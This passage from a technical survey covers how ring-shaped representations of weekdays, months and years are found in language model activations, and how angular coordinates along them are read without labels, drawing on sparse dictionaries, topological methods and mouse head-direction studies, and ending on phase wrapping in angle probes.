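where f is a point of the cloud, v sets the band's orientation, c its position and ε its relative width, here 0.1. If the cloud is really several one-dimensional features, many points will lie on a line where one of the coordinates is constant, and a band along that line will contain them. In one synthetic example the fullest band held 64% of the points, which suggests a mixture, and in another it held 18%. For a perfect, evenly filled ring, the fullest band lies just inside the edge and holds about 22%.

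Engels and colleagues computed both indices on the planes formed by successive pairs of principal components, averaged each index across the planes, and ranked the clusters by S(1 − M). A highly ranked cluster is not necessarily a ring, because many other shapes also have coordinates that depend on each other at every angle.

### The rings in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues first found the rings for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century by looking through plots of about 500 of the 1,000 clusters. When they then scored all 1,000, the three rings ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. A different combination of the two indices ranked them 8th, 105th and 12th. The scores can therefore shorten the search a good deal, but somebody still has to look at the top clusters and recognise what they contain.

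In Mistral, they inspected about 2,000 of the 2,700 clusters and again found weekdays and months, but nothing else that was both obviously interesting and clearly irreducible. The weekday ring had a "weekend" region between Saturday and Sunday, and tokens for "winter" fell between December and January. Searching ordinary text has the advantage of revealing both, which a template listing seven days or twelve months would have missed.

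The rings usually showed best in the second and third components because the first measured how strongly the cluster was active, so the whole shape resembles a cone with the ring as its cross-section. The rings consist of separate clumps, with nothing between neighbouring days. To test whether the gaps have meaning, Engels and colleagues projected phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" onto the plane of Mistral's weekday activations at layer 30. Early versions of each day shifted towards the previous day and late versions towards the next, as they would if the ring represented continuous time.

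Prior knowledge can also enter through the choice of clustering threshold. If the threshold is too low, all the directions merge into one cluster, and if it is too high, each direction forms its own. Engels and colleagues found that the weekday cluster persisted over a fairly wide range of intermediate thresholds, but they measured this by overlap with the weekday cluster they already knew. Someone searching for an unknown manifold would have no known cluster to compare against.

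It is unclear why thousands of clusters yielded so few rings. Engels and colleagues suggest that multi-dimensional features may be rare, that most may have more than two dimensions, that clustering may miss some, or that people may fail to interpret some.

### How dictionaries split a manifold

Bhalla and colleagues' work supports the explanation that clustering misses some manifolds. They distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent a manifold that needs k dimensions (two for a flat ring). In capture, the same set of at most k directions reconstructs the whole manifold. In shattering, each direction covers its own stretch of the manifold and is rarely active with the others. In dilution, several directions cover each stretch, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold.

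They prove that an idealised form of sparse coding captures a manifold if it reconstructs the manifold well, if some k dictionary directions span the manifold, and if every pair of directions in the dictionary has a similarity below 1/(2k − 1). For a ring, where k = 2, this limit is one third. Engels and colleagues' clustering relies on a fan of closely spaced directions, whose similarities exceed the limit.

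To test trained dictionaries, Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark of 48 manifolds, six variants each of eight types such as circles, spheres and Möbius strips, embedded in 128 dimensions. Each data point was the sum of points from four manifolds, so unlike the two-circle test, this one included superposition. They trained autoencoders with 512 directions, of which between 3 and 25 could be active at once. Capture was best at around four active directions and got worse with fewer or more. Even at four, capture can't have been complete, because most of the manifolds need at least two dimensions, and four directions can't span four such manifolds at once.

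Bhalla and colleagues then trained autoencoders of five designs on layer 19 activations of Llama 3.1 8B from 500 million tokens. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 directions, and most allowed or aimed for 64, 128 or 256 active entries. The main analysis used only the 16 of the 25 listed dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each known manifold, they added features one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept growing well after the number of features exceeded the manifold's own dimension, then levelled off. The dictionaries thus showed dilution, retaining the shape but spreading it over many partly redundant features.

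For year tokens, most of the dictionaries had some features that became active every ten years, following the last digit, and others that followed the decade. So 1947 and 1957 can share a feature that 1948 lacks. Clustering might therefore put the digit features in one group and the decade features in another, and neither group alone would contain the curve of years.

The details of the split also depend on the autoencoder's design. Features from different designs matched poorly when compared by direction or by activity on random text, but their activity patterns agreed closely on points from a known manifold. The manifold's shape is apparently more stable than the features that represent it, so an individual feature can be a poor guide to what a network represents.

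### Grouping features by when they are active

If similar directions don't reliably belong together, the pattern of activity may be a better guide. Bhalla and colleagues record each feature as sᵢ = 1 when it is active and −1 when it isn't, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

Here hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ for the direct link between features i and j, controlling for all the others. Under capture, the features for a manifold are active together, so J is positive. Under shattering, a feature for Monday is active only when the Tuesday feature is inactive, so J is strongly negative. Both signs indicate that features belong together, so the method groups features by the absolute value of J and then checks whether each group's activity is low-dimensional.

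In a comparison of five measures, J and a simpler measure of how often features are active together separated the features for colours, weekdays and temperature most clearly, while similarity of direction failed to separate them. The comparison used only the top three features for each concept, which Bhalla and colleagues had chosen with labels. Three features can be far apart on a ring and still be connected by a chain of others, so the result doesn't rule out the full clustering method, which found weekday rings in two models.

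Without labels, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias from one of the Llama dictionaries. It also found a manifold nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Restricted prompts can't easily lead to this kind of discovery. But dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative links without clear groups, and Bhalla and colleagues found real dictionaries in this state. They consider grouping features after training an unreliable workaround until autoencoders are designed to represent whole manifolds.

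### A cleaner weekday ring

A 2026 replication of Goodfire's weekday result tested whether a different kind of sparse dictionary shows the ring more clearly. It used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features are trained to reproduce computations in a network's current and later layers, whereas an autoencoder's features are trained to reconstruct the activation itself. The prompts asked Gemma 2 2B which day comes a given number of days after another. The experiment compared activations at the last token in layer 20 with the transcoder features computed from them. Both formed a ring with the days in the right order, but the points for each day were more tightly grouped in the transcoder features.

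At first the difference looked dramatic. The average activations for different days were almost identical by cosine similarity, while the averages for the transcoder features were clearly distinct. Most of this came from an offset shared by all the days. For a ring of radius r whose centre lies at a distance R from the origin, perpendicular to the ring's plane, two points separated by an angle Δ have a similarity of

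(R² + r² cos Δ)/(R² + r²).

If R is ten times r, even opposite points have a similarity of 0.98. Subtracting the mean from both representations removed much of the gap. The transcoder's ring still had the more regular pattern, with positive similarity between neighbouring days and negative similarity between all others. The raw activations instead grouped Friday, Saturday and Sunday together.

The transcoder's ring wasn't evenly spaced, either. Its longest gap between neighbouring days was 28% of the circumference, compared with 25% for the raw activations and 14% for even spacing. The experiment used restricted prompts and averaged the points for each day, so it shows that these features preserve a known ring but provides little evidence about whether they would help to find an unknown one.

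### Dividing up the whole space

Another approach divides the activation space into subspaces directly, without a dictionary. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) rotate the space and split the rotated coordinates into blocks. They choose the rotation that minimises the average distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour, measured separately within each block. If a block holds just one variable, such as the current token, many activations will nearly coincide there. If it mixes two variables, a close neighbour has to match on both, so the nearest neighbour tends to be further away. During training, the method merges blocks that still have high mutual information.

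In a toy model with two groups of 20 features compressed into 12 dimensions, the method recovered the two groups almost perfectly. In GPT-2 small, Huang and Hahn replaced one block of an activation at a time with its value from another input and measured how concentrated the effect on the output was in a few blocks. On a scale from 0 (evenly spread) to 1 (all in one block), their method averaged 0.71 over five tests, compared with 0.56 for clustered autoencoder features and 0.38 for the better of two PCA versions. They reported the best of their settings and used the same tests to choose the partition for their later examples, so their tuning used known mechanisms in GPT-2 as labels.

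The evidence for continuous variables is thinner. One block in layer 4 consistently tracked a token's position in the text. For an example at around position 118, the most similar activations within the block came from similar positions. In one of the five tests, on the last two digits of a year, the new method scored 0.72 and the clustered features 0.71, although the gap widened after adjusting for block size or variance. These results show which block represents a quantity, but not what curve it traces. Merging started from blocks of at least 32 dimensions, so GPT-2 small, with 768 dimensions, can have at most 24 blocks. A flat ring would occupy only two dimensions of a block, so finding it would require a further search within the block.

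Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the space by location, modelling activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B as a collection of Gaussian regions, each with a centre and its own main directions of variation. They report that these regions capture non-linear structure. A series of short, nearly straight pieces can then cover a curve. Superposition may be a problem for the centres. Bhalla and colleagues prove, for dictionaries made of points, that a point fitted to the sum of two manifolds generally lies away from both, because it stands for a particular combination such as "March" in a French sentence. If the same is true of a region's centre, any separation of month from language would have to come from the directions within the region.

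## Reading coordinates along a manifold without labels

After a search has isolated a ring of weekdays, each activation is still a point in a few dimensions. Reading its position along the ring requires a coordinate, a number that changes steadily around the ring. Four algorithms can assign this coordinate without labels. The best tests of them come from neuroscience, where experimenters can film which way an animal is facing, fit the coordinate without using that record, and then compare the two.

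### The angle in a plane

If the ring looks round in two components, trigonometry is enough. Subtract the mean of the cloud, call a point's two coordinates a and b, and compute

θ = atan2(b, a).

The function atan2 gives the direction of the point from the centre. It uses the signs of both coordinates, whereas the plain arctangent of b/a can't distinguish a point from the one opposite.

The formula returns an angle for every point, whatever the shape of the cloud. It therefore works even if the ring has a gap, but its output doesn't show when the points form an arc that never closes. Noise of size σ along the ring causes an error of about σ/r radians, where r is the radius. If the radius is five times the noise, the typical error is about 11 degrees. Points near the centre get almost random angles.

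Uneven sampling moves the centre. Suppose a quarter of the points sit at one spot on the ring and the rest are spread evenly. The mean then lies a quarter of a radius towards that spot, and angles measured from it can be wrong by up to arcsin(0.25), or about 14 degrees. A stretched ring also distorts the angle. If the ring is twice as wide as it is tall, a point that belongs at 45 degrees reads as about 27. Dividing each component by its standard deviation corrects the stretch, provided the sampling is even.

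Crossings are worse, because two parts of the ring can land on the same point in the plane. In the co-occurrence account of the months, the ring consists of pairs of waves with one, two, three or more cycles per year. Someone who picked the pair with two cycles would still see a circle, but January and July would coincide on it, and no formula could separate them using those two components alone.

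### A curve through the cloud

Chaudhuri and colleagues introduced spline parameterisation for unsupervised decoding, or SPUD, in their 2019 work on head direction in mice. The method fits a smooth curve through the cloud of points and reads each point's position from the nearest place on the curve, so the ring doesn't have to be flat or round.

Xia, Marks and colleagues (2021), in *Stable representation of a naturalistic movie emerges from episodic activity*, used SPUD to read how far through a film a mouse was. Nine mice watched the same 30-second clip 30 times in each weekly session for five to seven weeks, while a microscope recorded between 49 and 353 neurons in each of ten patches of visual cortex. The researchers rebuilt the activity from 40 components to reduce noise, then compressed it with Isomap, which preserves distances measured along a graph of nearest neighbours. This graph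 is much like the one that put the years in order in GPT-2. Because the clip played in a loop, the activity formed a ring.

They fitted the spline to a random 80% of the time points and measured coordinates along it from an arbitrary starting point. They assigned each remaining time point the coordinate of the nearest point on the spline, then shifted and flipped the coordinates to match the true time in the film as closely as possible.

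This last step, anchoring, used the true times of the same held-out points that were used to measure the error. The effect on the score must have been tiny, because the labels determined only one shift and one choice of direction, and each patch had between 10,500 and 14,700 held-out time points. With only a handful of points, this reuse would be a serious flaw.

The decoded time followed the true time closely, with smaller errors than linear decoders. A spline fitted to half of the first week's trials also worked in later weeks. Its errors were not significantly different then (p = 0.11), even though the responses of individual neurons had changed. In eight of the ten patches, activity varied less along the curve than at right angles to it, and movement at right angles does not change the nearest point on the curve. The other two patches had only 49 and 88 neurons and showed no clear ring.

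Xia and colleagues also observed how the method fails. When the neurons were only weakly active, the points fell into the middle of the ring, where opposite sides are about equally near. Deleting the bursts of activity in one stretch of the film made that stretch of the ring collapse. Shuffling the components to destroy the coordination between bursts made much of the ring collapse, and different moments of the film overlapped. If the data had a gap, no points would guide the spline across it, and it might take a shortcut. If two stretches far apart along the curve are separated by less than the noise level, the nearest point can be on the wrong stretch, with an error of up to half the ring.

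### Spreading a coordinate around a loop

Topological methods can find the loop and its coordinate together, without a plane or starting curve. Rybakken, Baas and Dunn (2018), in *Decoding of neural data using cohomological feature extraction*, adapted a method that de Silva, Morozov and Vejdemo-Johansson developed. The adapted method has five steps.

1. Choose a distance ε, draw an edge between every two points closer than ε, and fill in a triangle wherever three points are all joined.
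2. Increase ε from zero. Loops appear when edges close around a hole and disappear when triangles fill it. Keep the loop that survives the longest range, from a to b, and fix ε near the end of that range. Rybakken and colleagues used a + 0.9(b − a).
3. Give each edge from p to q a whole number α(pq), so that α(pq) + α(qr) = α(pr) on every filled triangle but the numbers add up to 1 around the loop. This assignment is called an integer cocycle. One can picture a cut across the ring: an edge that crosses it forwards counts 1, an edge that crosses it backwards counts −1, and all the others count 0.
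4. Find a number f(p) for each point that minimises Σ(f(q) − f(p) + α(pq))² over all the edges.
5. Keep only the remainder modulo 1, θ(p) = f(p) mod 1, and multiply by 360 for degrees.

As an example, suppose the points are the twelve months, with an edge from each month to the next, and α is 1 from December to January and 0 elsewhere. Around the full year the differences in f cancel, so the twelve bracketed terms add up to 1. The sum of their squares is smallest when each term is 1/12, so the coordinate rises by 1/12 each month. From December to January f drops by 11/12, which is the same as a rise of 1/12 when whole turns are ignored.

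The sum of squares ignores distance, which makes the method sensitive to uneven sampling. Suppose that each month is a tight cluster and that ten edges join each pair of neighbouring months, except December and January, which are joined by only one. Each step's share of the circle is inversely proportional to its number of edges, so the step from December to January takes up 1/(1 + 11/10), or 48%, of the circle, and the other eleven steps share the remaining 52%.

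Rybakken and colleagues ran into this problem in their recordings. Their remedy, which they describe as heuristic, is to find the shortest cycle through each edge, count how many of these cycles use a given edge, and weight that edge by the count divided by its squared length. In the example, every cycle has to use the edge from December to January, so its weight becomes large enough to restore equal twelfths.

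A wide gap can hide the loop. On a flat circle, an edge that bridges a gap of more than 120 degrees is longer than the sides of the largest triangle that fits inside the circle. By the time ε reaches that length, a triangle already fills the hole, so the loop vanishes at the moment it forms. Stray points inside the ring also shorten the loop's life, and noise creates other short-lived loops. Rybakken and colleagues reduced each recording to 100 points and moved them towards the denser parts of the cloud, but the loop still didn't always stand out. He, Tuerhong and colleagues (2026) add a comparison with shuffled data in *CANNs*, a software toolkit for this kind of analysis, to test whether a loop is significant.

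Projecting onto too few components can make the ring cross itself, for example in a figure of eight. A figure of eight has two loops, and a coordinate built from one of them stays constant around the other. Rybakken and colleagues kept six components and assumed this was enough to avoid crossings.

### A model with the ring built in

The fourth algorithm works in the opposite direction and asks which positions would best explain the activity. Jensen, Kao and colleagues (2020), in *Manifold GPLVMs for discovering non-Euclidean latent structure in neural data*, assume that in time bin j the brain represents an unknown angle gⱼ, and that neuron i has a smooth tuning curve fᵢ giving its average response at each angle. The recorded activity is then

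yᵢⱼ = fᵢ(gⱼ) + noise.

Both the angles and the curves are unknown. The method treats each curve as a random function whose values at two angles g and g′ have covariance

α² exp(−(1 − cos(g − g′))/ℓ²),

where α sets the curve's height and ℓ how slowly it varies. The cosine makes the curve join up at 360 degrees. Fitting adjusts everything together to maximise a lower bound on the probability of the data. In a language model, the coordinates of the activation would take the place of neurons, and tokens the place of time bins.

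Each estimated angle comes with an uncertainty, which the other three algorithms don't provide. In recordings from the fruit fly's compass circuit, this uncertainty grew when the neurons were less active. Researchers can also fit the same data with a line, a torus or a sphere and compare how well each predicts activity left out of the fit. In all 30 synthetic datasets, drawn from three spaces, the correct space gave the best predictions.

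Uneven sampling does less harm here, because the model's prior is uniform over angles and doesn't push the points apart. In a gap between samples, however, only the smoothness assumption constrains the fit. Fitting can also get stuck early with the estimate of each angle spread over the whole ring, which Jensen and colleagues prevent with a warm-up phase that holds some parameters fixed. Where the ring crosses itself, two angles produce the same activity. The correct estimate would then have a peak at each angle, but the model can only represent uncertainty with a single peak.

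### Head direction, recorded and withheld

Some neurons in the mouse brain are active mainly when the animal faces a particular way, and together they act as a compass. Peyrache and colleagues recorded these cells in mice moving freely in a box while a camera tracked two lights on each mouse's head. The tracking gave later researchers the true head angle to check their readouts against.

Rybakken and colleagues applied their method to data from seven of these mice. They smoothed the activity over about a second, found the longest-lived loop and read off an angle every 25.6 milliseconds. They then kept only the neurons whose activity depended on that angle and repeated the analysis with finer smoothing. Neither round used the tracked heading. After they rotated the decoded angle to best fit the heading, the two corresponded very well.

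For one recording, Rybakken and colleagues tested whether the decoded angle or the angle measured by camera better explained the neurons' activity at each moment. They found 90 episodes in which the decoded angle was clearly better, lasting 2.01 seconds on average, or about three minutes in total. The recordings lasted 30 to 40 minutes. They suggest that the mouse's internal sense of direction may have drifted or been distorted by its surroundings, that the cells may follow something close to head direction, such as gaze, or that the camera measurement was sometimes wrong. The comparison also favours the decoded angle, because that angle was computed from the same neural activity it had to explain.

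Jensen and colleagues analysed one session of 29 neurons in half-second time bins. Their inferred angle was highly correlated with the true heading. A ring predicted held-out data better than a line, with a log-likelihood ratio of 127 ± 30 (mean and standard error over ten splits of the data). They also fitted the model to the same neurons during REM sleep, when there is no outward heading to record. The tuning curves resembled those from waking after the researchers corrected for the offset between the two sets.

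These results overlap because three of the papers use the same recording session from mouse 28. Chaudhuri and colleagues analysed it with SPUD, Rybakken and colleagues counted the 90 episodes in it, and Jensen and colleagues used it after Chaudhuri and colleagues had. Agreement on this session shows that different algorithms can recover the same ring, but the six other mice are better evidence that the ring can be found in other animals.

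The electrodes were also placed favourably, in two regions known for head-direction cells, so the ring accounted for much of the variation and six principal components were enough to contain it. In a language model processing ordinary text, a search has to isolate a ring before any of these algorithms can recover coordinates along it.

*Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (Grande and Meilă, 2026) introduces CIRCOL, a method for identifying what a loop represents. The researcher supplies a list of candidate angles, and CIRCOL checks which of them runs around the loop. For each candidate, it records the change in angle along every edge of the neighbour graph, taking the shorter way round, and compares these changes with those of the smoothed cocycle. The result is close to the number of full turns the candidate makes in one trip around the loop. An irrelevant angle scores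 about 0, the right one 1 or −1, and a doubled version of it 2.

CIRCOL then selects the candidate with the smallest sum of squared changes, which rules out the doubled version, whose sum is four times as large. The sum gives less weight to edges in crowded parts of the cloud. Grande and Meilă prove that this weighting corrects for uneven sampling as the number of points grows, provided the points lie on the manifold without noise.

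One test of CIRCOL used a recording of mouse head-direction cells, taking seven cells whose preferred directions covered the circle and treating their order as unknown. Ignoring starting point and direction, seven cells can be arranged around a circle in 7!/(7 × 2) = 360 ways. Each arrangement defined a candidate angle, and CIRCOL selected the correct one, which a random choice would do once in 360 times.

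The selection used no headings, but earlier steps did. The researchers built the point cloud from cells already annotated as head-direction cells, and they needed the cells' preferred directions to choose seven that covered the circle. The experiment shows that the shape of the activity contains the cells' order, but not that the method could have picked out the right cells from an unsorted recording. It also tested only one set of seven.

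### What the activations leave open

All of these studies had to rotate, shift or flip their readouts, or ignore such differences, before comparing them with the truth. No method that uses only the activations could have avoided this. Let θ be the true angle and φ(θ) the activation that represents it. Suppose we rename every position θ′ = h(θ), where h is any continuous one-to-one map of the circle onto itself, and let φ′(θ′) = φ(h⁻¹(θ′)). Then φ′(θ′) = φ(θ), so the activations are unchanged. The method must therefore give the same answer whether θ or θ′ is the truth, so it can't be right in both cases.

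The map h can move the origin, reverse the direction, and stretch some parts of the ring while squeezing others. Only the order of the points around the ring survives these changes. Recovering the spacing requires a further assumption.

One can assume that equal distances along the curve correspond to equal changes in the value. This restricts h to maps that preserve distance, which on a circle are the shifts θ′ = c + θ and the reversals θ′ = c − θ. SPUD relies on this assumption when it measures position by length along the spline. The assumption worked for the film because the mouse's neurons represented time evenly along the ring. Xia and colleagues could confirm this only by comparing the readout with true time. Jensen and colleagues' model relies on a related assumption, that tuning curves vary equally fast everywhere, and leaves the same shift and reversal undetermined.

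In other cases, distance is a poor measure of position. The weekdays on the transcoder's ring are unevenly spaced, and the longest step between neighboring days is 101 degrees, compared with 51 if they were evenly spaced. Reading position by distance would therefore count that one-day step as almost two days.

Another approach is to assume how often each value occurs. If all headings are equally common, a stretch of the ring that holds a tenth of the points must cover 36 degrees, however long it is. This can contradict the assumption that equal distances along the ring are equal changes in heading. If a quarter of the ring's length holds half the points, that stretch covers 90 degrees under the distance assumption and 180 under the frequency assumption, and which is right can't be determined from the activations alone. If the researcher knows that the values follow a particular uneven distribution,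 matching its peaks to the densest parts of the ring may also fix the origin and direction, but this uses aggregate information about the labels.

Retraining the network wouldn't help either. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a representation that comes out the same in every training run, apart from a simple transformation, and one that matches the real quantities behind the data. A ring that is the same in every run can still have the wrong spacing. They also point out that only a convention can settle some choices, such as whether a horizontal coordinate runs left to right or right to left. The same ambiguity affects label-free probes for truth, which can find an axis without showing which end is "true".

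### How many labels anchor a ring

If the spacing is known, the true angle is t = c + su, where u is the label-free angle, c is a constant, and s is 1 or −1. Two labelled points, such as January and February, determine both c and s, provided they aren't opposite each other.

*Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Li, 2026) generalises this count. If two representations differ by an unknown rotation or reflection in k dimensions, k matched points in general position determine the transformation, and k − 1 leave a reflection undecided. For a flat ring centred on zero, k = 2, so two matched points are enough unless they are opposite each other. Opposite points count as only one because they lie on the same line through the centre.

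When the readings are noisy, the choice of points matters. If the first two labels are an angle Δ apart, the two possible directions predict differences of Δ and −Δ, which are furthest apart when Δ is 90 degrees. If each reading has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 15 degrees, we almost never choose the wrong direction from two labels 90 degrees apart, but we do about 8% of the time from two labels 30 degrees apart, like January and February. Once the direction is right, averaging over n labels reduces the error in the origin to 15/√n degrees, or 5 degrees with nine labels.

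If only the order of points around the circle is known, it takes three labels to establish the direction. Two aren't enough because one can travel from the first to the second either way round, whereas three points are in either clockwise or anticlockwise order. A point between two neighbouring labels could have any value between theirs. With n labels spread evenly over the true values, guessing the middle of the interval limits the error to 180/n degrees, so guaranteeing an error of at most 5 degrees takes 36 labels.

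Correcting a smooth distortion takes far fewer labels. Suppose the true angle, in radians, is t = u + 0.3 sin u, so the uncorrected reading u is wrong by up to 17 degrees. Straight-line interpolation between n labels spaced evenly in u leaves an error of at most about 85/n² degrees. Six labels bring the error below 2.4 degrees, but the researcher must have some reason to believe that the distortion is smooth. If each month or weekday forms its own cluster, two labels are again enough, because one can count clusters instead of measuring distances.

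The table compares these cases with fitting a probe from the start. It gives the smallest number of labels that works without noise.

| What the researcher already has | What the labels must determine | Fewest labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ring with correct spacing | Origin and direction | 2, not opposite |
| Open curve with even spacing | Origin, direction and scale | 2 |
| Plane holding a stretched or off-centre circle | Six weights that convert the plane to sine and cosine | 3, not in a straight line |
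| Correct order around a ring, spacing unknown | Direction, then the value along every stretch | 3 for direction, 36 for a guaranteed 5 degrees |
| Raw activations of length 2,304 | 4,610 weights of a sine-cosine probe | 2,305 without a penalty |

The method in the third row is a compromise between anchoring and full supervision, which Engels and colleagues used for weekdays. It also corrects the stretch and misplaced centre that distort the angles atan2 gives, but only if the ring is a stretched circle whose values were evenly spaced before stretching.

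A supervised probe can need fewer labels than the last row gives, because a penalty on large weights lets it work with fewer examples than weights. But it also needs enough labels to learn to ignore other concepts, which the last row doesn't account for. A label-free method avoids most of this labeling only if its search has already removed those concepts.

Labels used for anchoring can't also measure the accuracy of the readout, however many there are. A single label will fit any ring, and two suitable labels from a perfect ring will fit exactly. A researcher with only a few labels should therefore set some aside before anchoring, preferably from parts of the ring far from the anchors, where spacing errors would be easiest to see.

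## Phase wrapping in angular readouts

The number that marks a position on a ring has to jump somewhere. When a compass needle turns smoothly past north, its reading jumps from 359 degrees to 0. This jump, known as phase wrapping, causes errors whenever a calculation treats an angle as an ordinary number.

A probe for compass heading might give readings of 345 and 15 degrees. Both are close to north, but their arithmetic mean is 180 degrees, which is south. To average them as angles, one can treat each reading as an arrow of length 1 and add the arrows, as *A High-Level Track Fusion Scheme for Circular Quantities* (2022) does. The two sines, −0.259 and 0.259, cancel and the cosines add up, so the sum points to 0 degrees. The length of the sum divided by the number of arrows is the mean resultant length, which is 0.966 here. It is 1 if all the readings agree and 0 if they cancel out.

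Dates wrap in the same way. *Evaluation of Circular Logistic Regression Models with Asymmetric Link Functions* (2026) converts an elapsed time X in a cycle of length k into the angle 360·X/k. Mid-December and mid-January become 345 and 15 degrees, and their arithmetic mean is 180 degrees, the start of July.

### Regression on a raw angle

The 61% limit for a linear probe predicting a raw angle from a flat ring takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose that the activations lie on a perfect ring without noise, with θ spread evenly from 0 to 2π radians. Only two coordinates vary, so the probe can only produce

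a + b cos θ + c sin θ.

Over a full circle, the cosine and sine each have mean 0 and variance 1/2, and they are uncorrelated, so we can find the coefficients separately. The constant a is the mean angle, π. The average of θ cos θ is 0, which makes b zero. The average of θ sin θ is −1, and dividing by 1/2 gives c = −2. The best fit is therefore

θ̂ = π − 2 sin θ.

The variance of 2 sin θ is 2, and the variance of θ is (2π)²/12 = π²/3, so R² = 2/(π²/3) = 6/π², or about 0.61.

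The predictions range only from 65 to 295 degrees, so the probe never predicts a heading within 65 degrees of north. It predicts 180 degrees for north, the same as for south. The activations contain the heading exactly, and the error comes entirely from the target. Relabelling east as zero would leave R² unchanged but move the worst errors to east, so relabelling is a simple check for wrapping.

The R² limit of 0.61 rises slightly when there are only a few evenly spaced values. With n values, the limit is 6/[(n² − 1) sin²(π/n)], which is 0.66 for seven weekdays and 0.63 for twelve months. It also rises if the ring bends through further dimensions. For a continuous ring whose activations contain waves with one, two and three cycles per turn, the limit is (6/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9), or 0.83. The month rings in language models contain such higher-frequency waves, so a raw-angle score above 0.61 doesn't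 rule out a ring.

### A sine-cosine probe on a straight line

The opposite mismatch occurs when the activations lie on a straight line and the probe predicts the sine and cosine. Each prediction then has the form a + bθ. With a single predictor, R² is the squared correlation, which is the same whichever variable is the target. The sine therefore scores 0.61 again, while the cosine scores 0 because it is uncorrelated with θ. These scores assume that the line starts at an angle of 0. If it started at 45 degrees, the sine and cosine would each score 0.30.

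The recovered angle is worse than a score of 0.61 might suggest. The best prediction is (3/π²)(π − θ) for the sine and 0 everywhere for the cosine, so the recovered angle is 90 degrees for the whole first half of the line and 270 degrees for the second half.

The table compares the best possible scores, without noise, for these two shapes and two others.

| Shape of the representation | R², raw angle | R², sine | R², cosine |
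|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ring | 0.61 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight line | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |
| One turn of a helix | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A separate direction for each value | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing a linear probe's score on the raw angle with its score on the angle's sine and cosine can distinguish a clean ring from a clean line, but not a helix from a set of unrelated categories. If a network gave each weekday its own direction, a linear probe could assign the days any numbers, including the sines and cosines of seven angles, so both scores would be high, as they would be for a helix. Noise also makes a ring harder to distinguish from a line, since a raw-angle score of 0.6 could come from a perfect ring or a noisy line.

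### What a sine-cosine probe returns

Predicting cos θ and sin θ instead of the angle θ solves the wrapping problem for a ring, because both vary smoothly where θ wraps from 2π to 0. In *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018) point out that assigning every rotation in a plane a single number from 0 to 2π always creates a break, which the pair (cos θ, sin θ) avoids. A linear probe can't reproduce that break because its output changes continuously with the activation. Zhou and colleagues also show that the smallest continuous representation of three-dimensional rotations uses five numbers.

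Meilán-Vila, Francisco-Fernández and colleagues (2020), in *Nonparametric multivariate regression estimation for circular responses*, give the statistical basis for using two outputs. They fit separate regressions for the angle's sine and cosine, then compute the angle as atan2(sine, cosine). If the regressions recover the true average sine and cosine for each input, this angle minimises the average of 1 − cos(error), a circular counterpart of squared error.

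Under the same condition, the length of the output, √(sine² + cosine²), is the mean resultant length of the angles compatible with the input. It is close to 1 when the activation nearly determines the angle and close to 0 when the activation barely constrains it. *On the generalized circular projected Cauchy distribution* (2026) gives the circular standard deviation as √(−2 ln ρ) for a mean resultant length ρ, so a length of 0.5 corresponds to a spread of about 67 degrees.

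However, two equally likely headings 120 degrees apart also give a length of 0.5, and the recovered angle then lies midway between them. A ridge penalty also shortens the output, even when the activation contains the angle exactly. The length can also be misleading if the representation doesn't have the shape the probe needs. On the straight line described above, the output near θ = 0 has a length of 0.95 but points 90 degrees away from the true angle. Before treating length as confidence, a researcher should check on held-out examples that longer outputs have smaller errors.

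### Scoring the recovered angle

The score has to respect the ring as well. If the truth is 10 degrees and the readout gives 350, subtraction gives an error of 340 although the two are only 20 degrees apart. The usual circular error is

d = min(|θ̂ − θ|, 360 − |θ̂ − θ|),

which can't exceed 180 and averages 90 for random guesses.

Circular correlation measures whether two sets of angles vary together. A common version compares all pairs of examples:

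ρ = Σ sin(αᵢ − αⱼ) sin(βᵢ − βⱼ) / √[Σ sin²(αᵢ − αⱼ) · Σ sin²(βᵢ − βⱼ)],

where α is the true angle and β the reading. It equals 1 if the readings differ from the truth by a constant and −1 if they also run the other way round. This makes it useful for a label-free coordinate that nobody has anchored yet, but a readout that is wrong by 180 degrees everywhere still scores 1. For an anchored readout, the correlation needs to come with the average circular error.

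### Bins and smoothed neighbours

A probe can divide the circle into bins and predict a probability for each, instead of predicting coordinates. These probabilities can have two separate peaks, which a single predicted vector cannot represent. However, as with the bank of classifiers for character counts, the usual training loss does not account for which bins are neighbours. Smoothed labels do, by assigning part of the target probability to neighbouring bins, including across the boundary between 359 and 0 degrees.

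*Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (Woehrer, 2026) compared five methods of estimating how far a photograph had been rotated, using sixteen image networks. It tested one method, classification into bins, both with and without smoothed labels. The small-data column below gives the median error over the sixteen networks after training on 1,474 photographs. The large-data column gives the median error over three networks trained on about 83,000.

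| Method | Training target | Error, small data | Error, large data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct angle | One number, scored by circular error | 15.42° | 64.77° |
| Unit vector | Sine and cosine | 2.55° | 5.05° |
| Phase-shifting coder | Three cosines a third of a turn apart | 2.70° | 4.80° |
| Plain bins | One of 360 bins | 3.30° | 4.58° |
| Bins with smoothed labels | The true bin and its neighbours | 1.86° | 4.09° |
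| Circular Gaussian | A bell curve over 360 bins | 2.16° | 4.75° |

Direct-angle prediction did badly even though its training loss measured distance the shorter way around the circle. Its average error exceeded 60 degrees on five of the sixteen networks, so a circular loss doesn't remove the break in a one-number output. The unit-vector method also included a small penalty for outputs whose length differed from 1. Woehrer removed this penalty on four networks, and it made little difference. The errors were between 2.01 and 3.37 degrees, compared with 7.88 to 70.07 for direct angles, so the improvement came from having two outputs.

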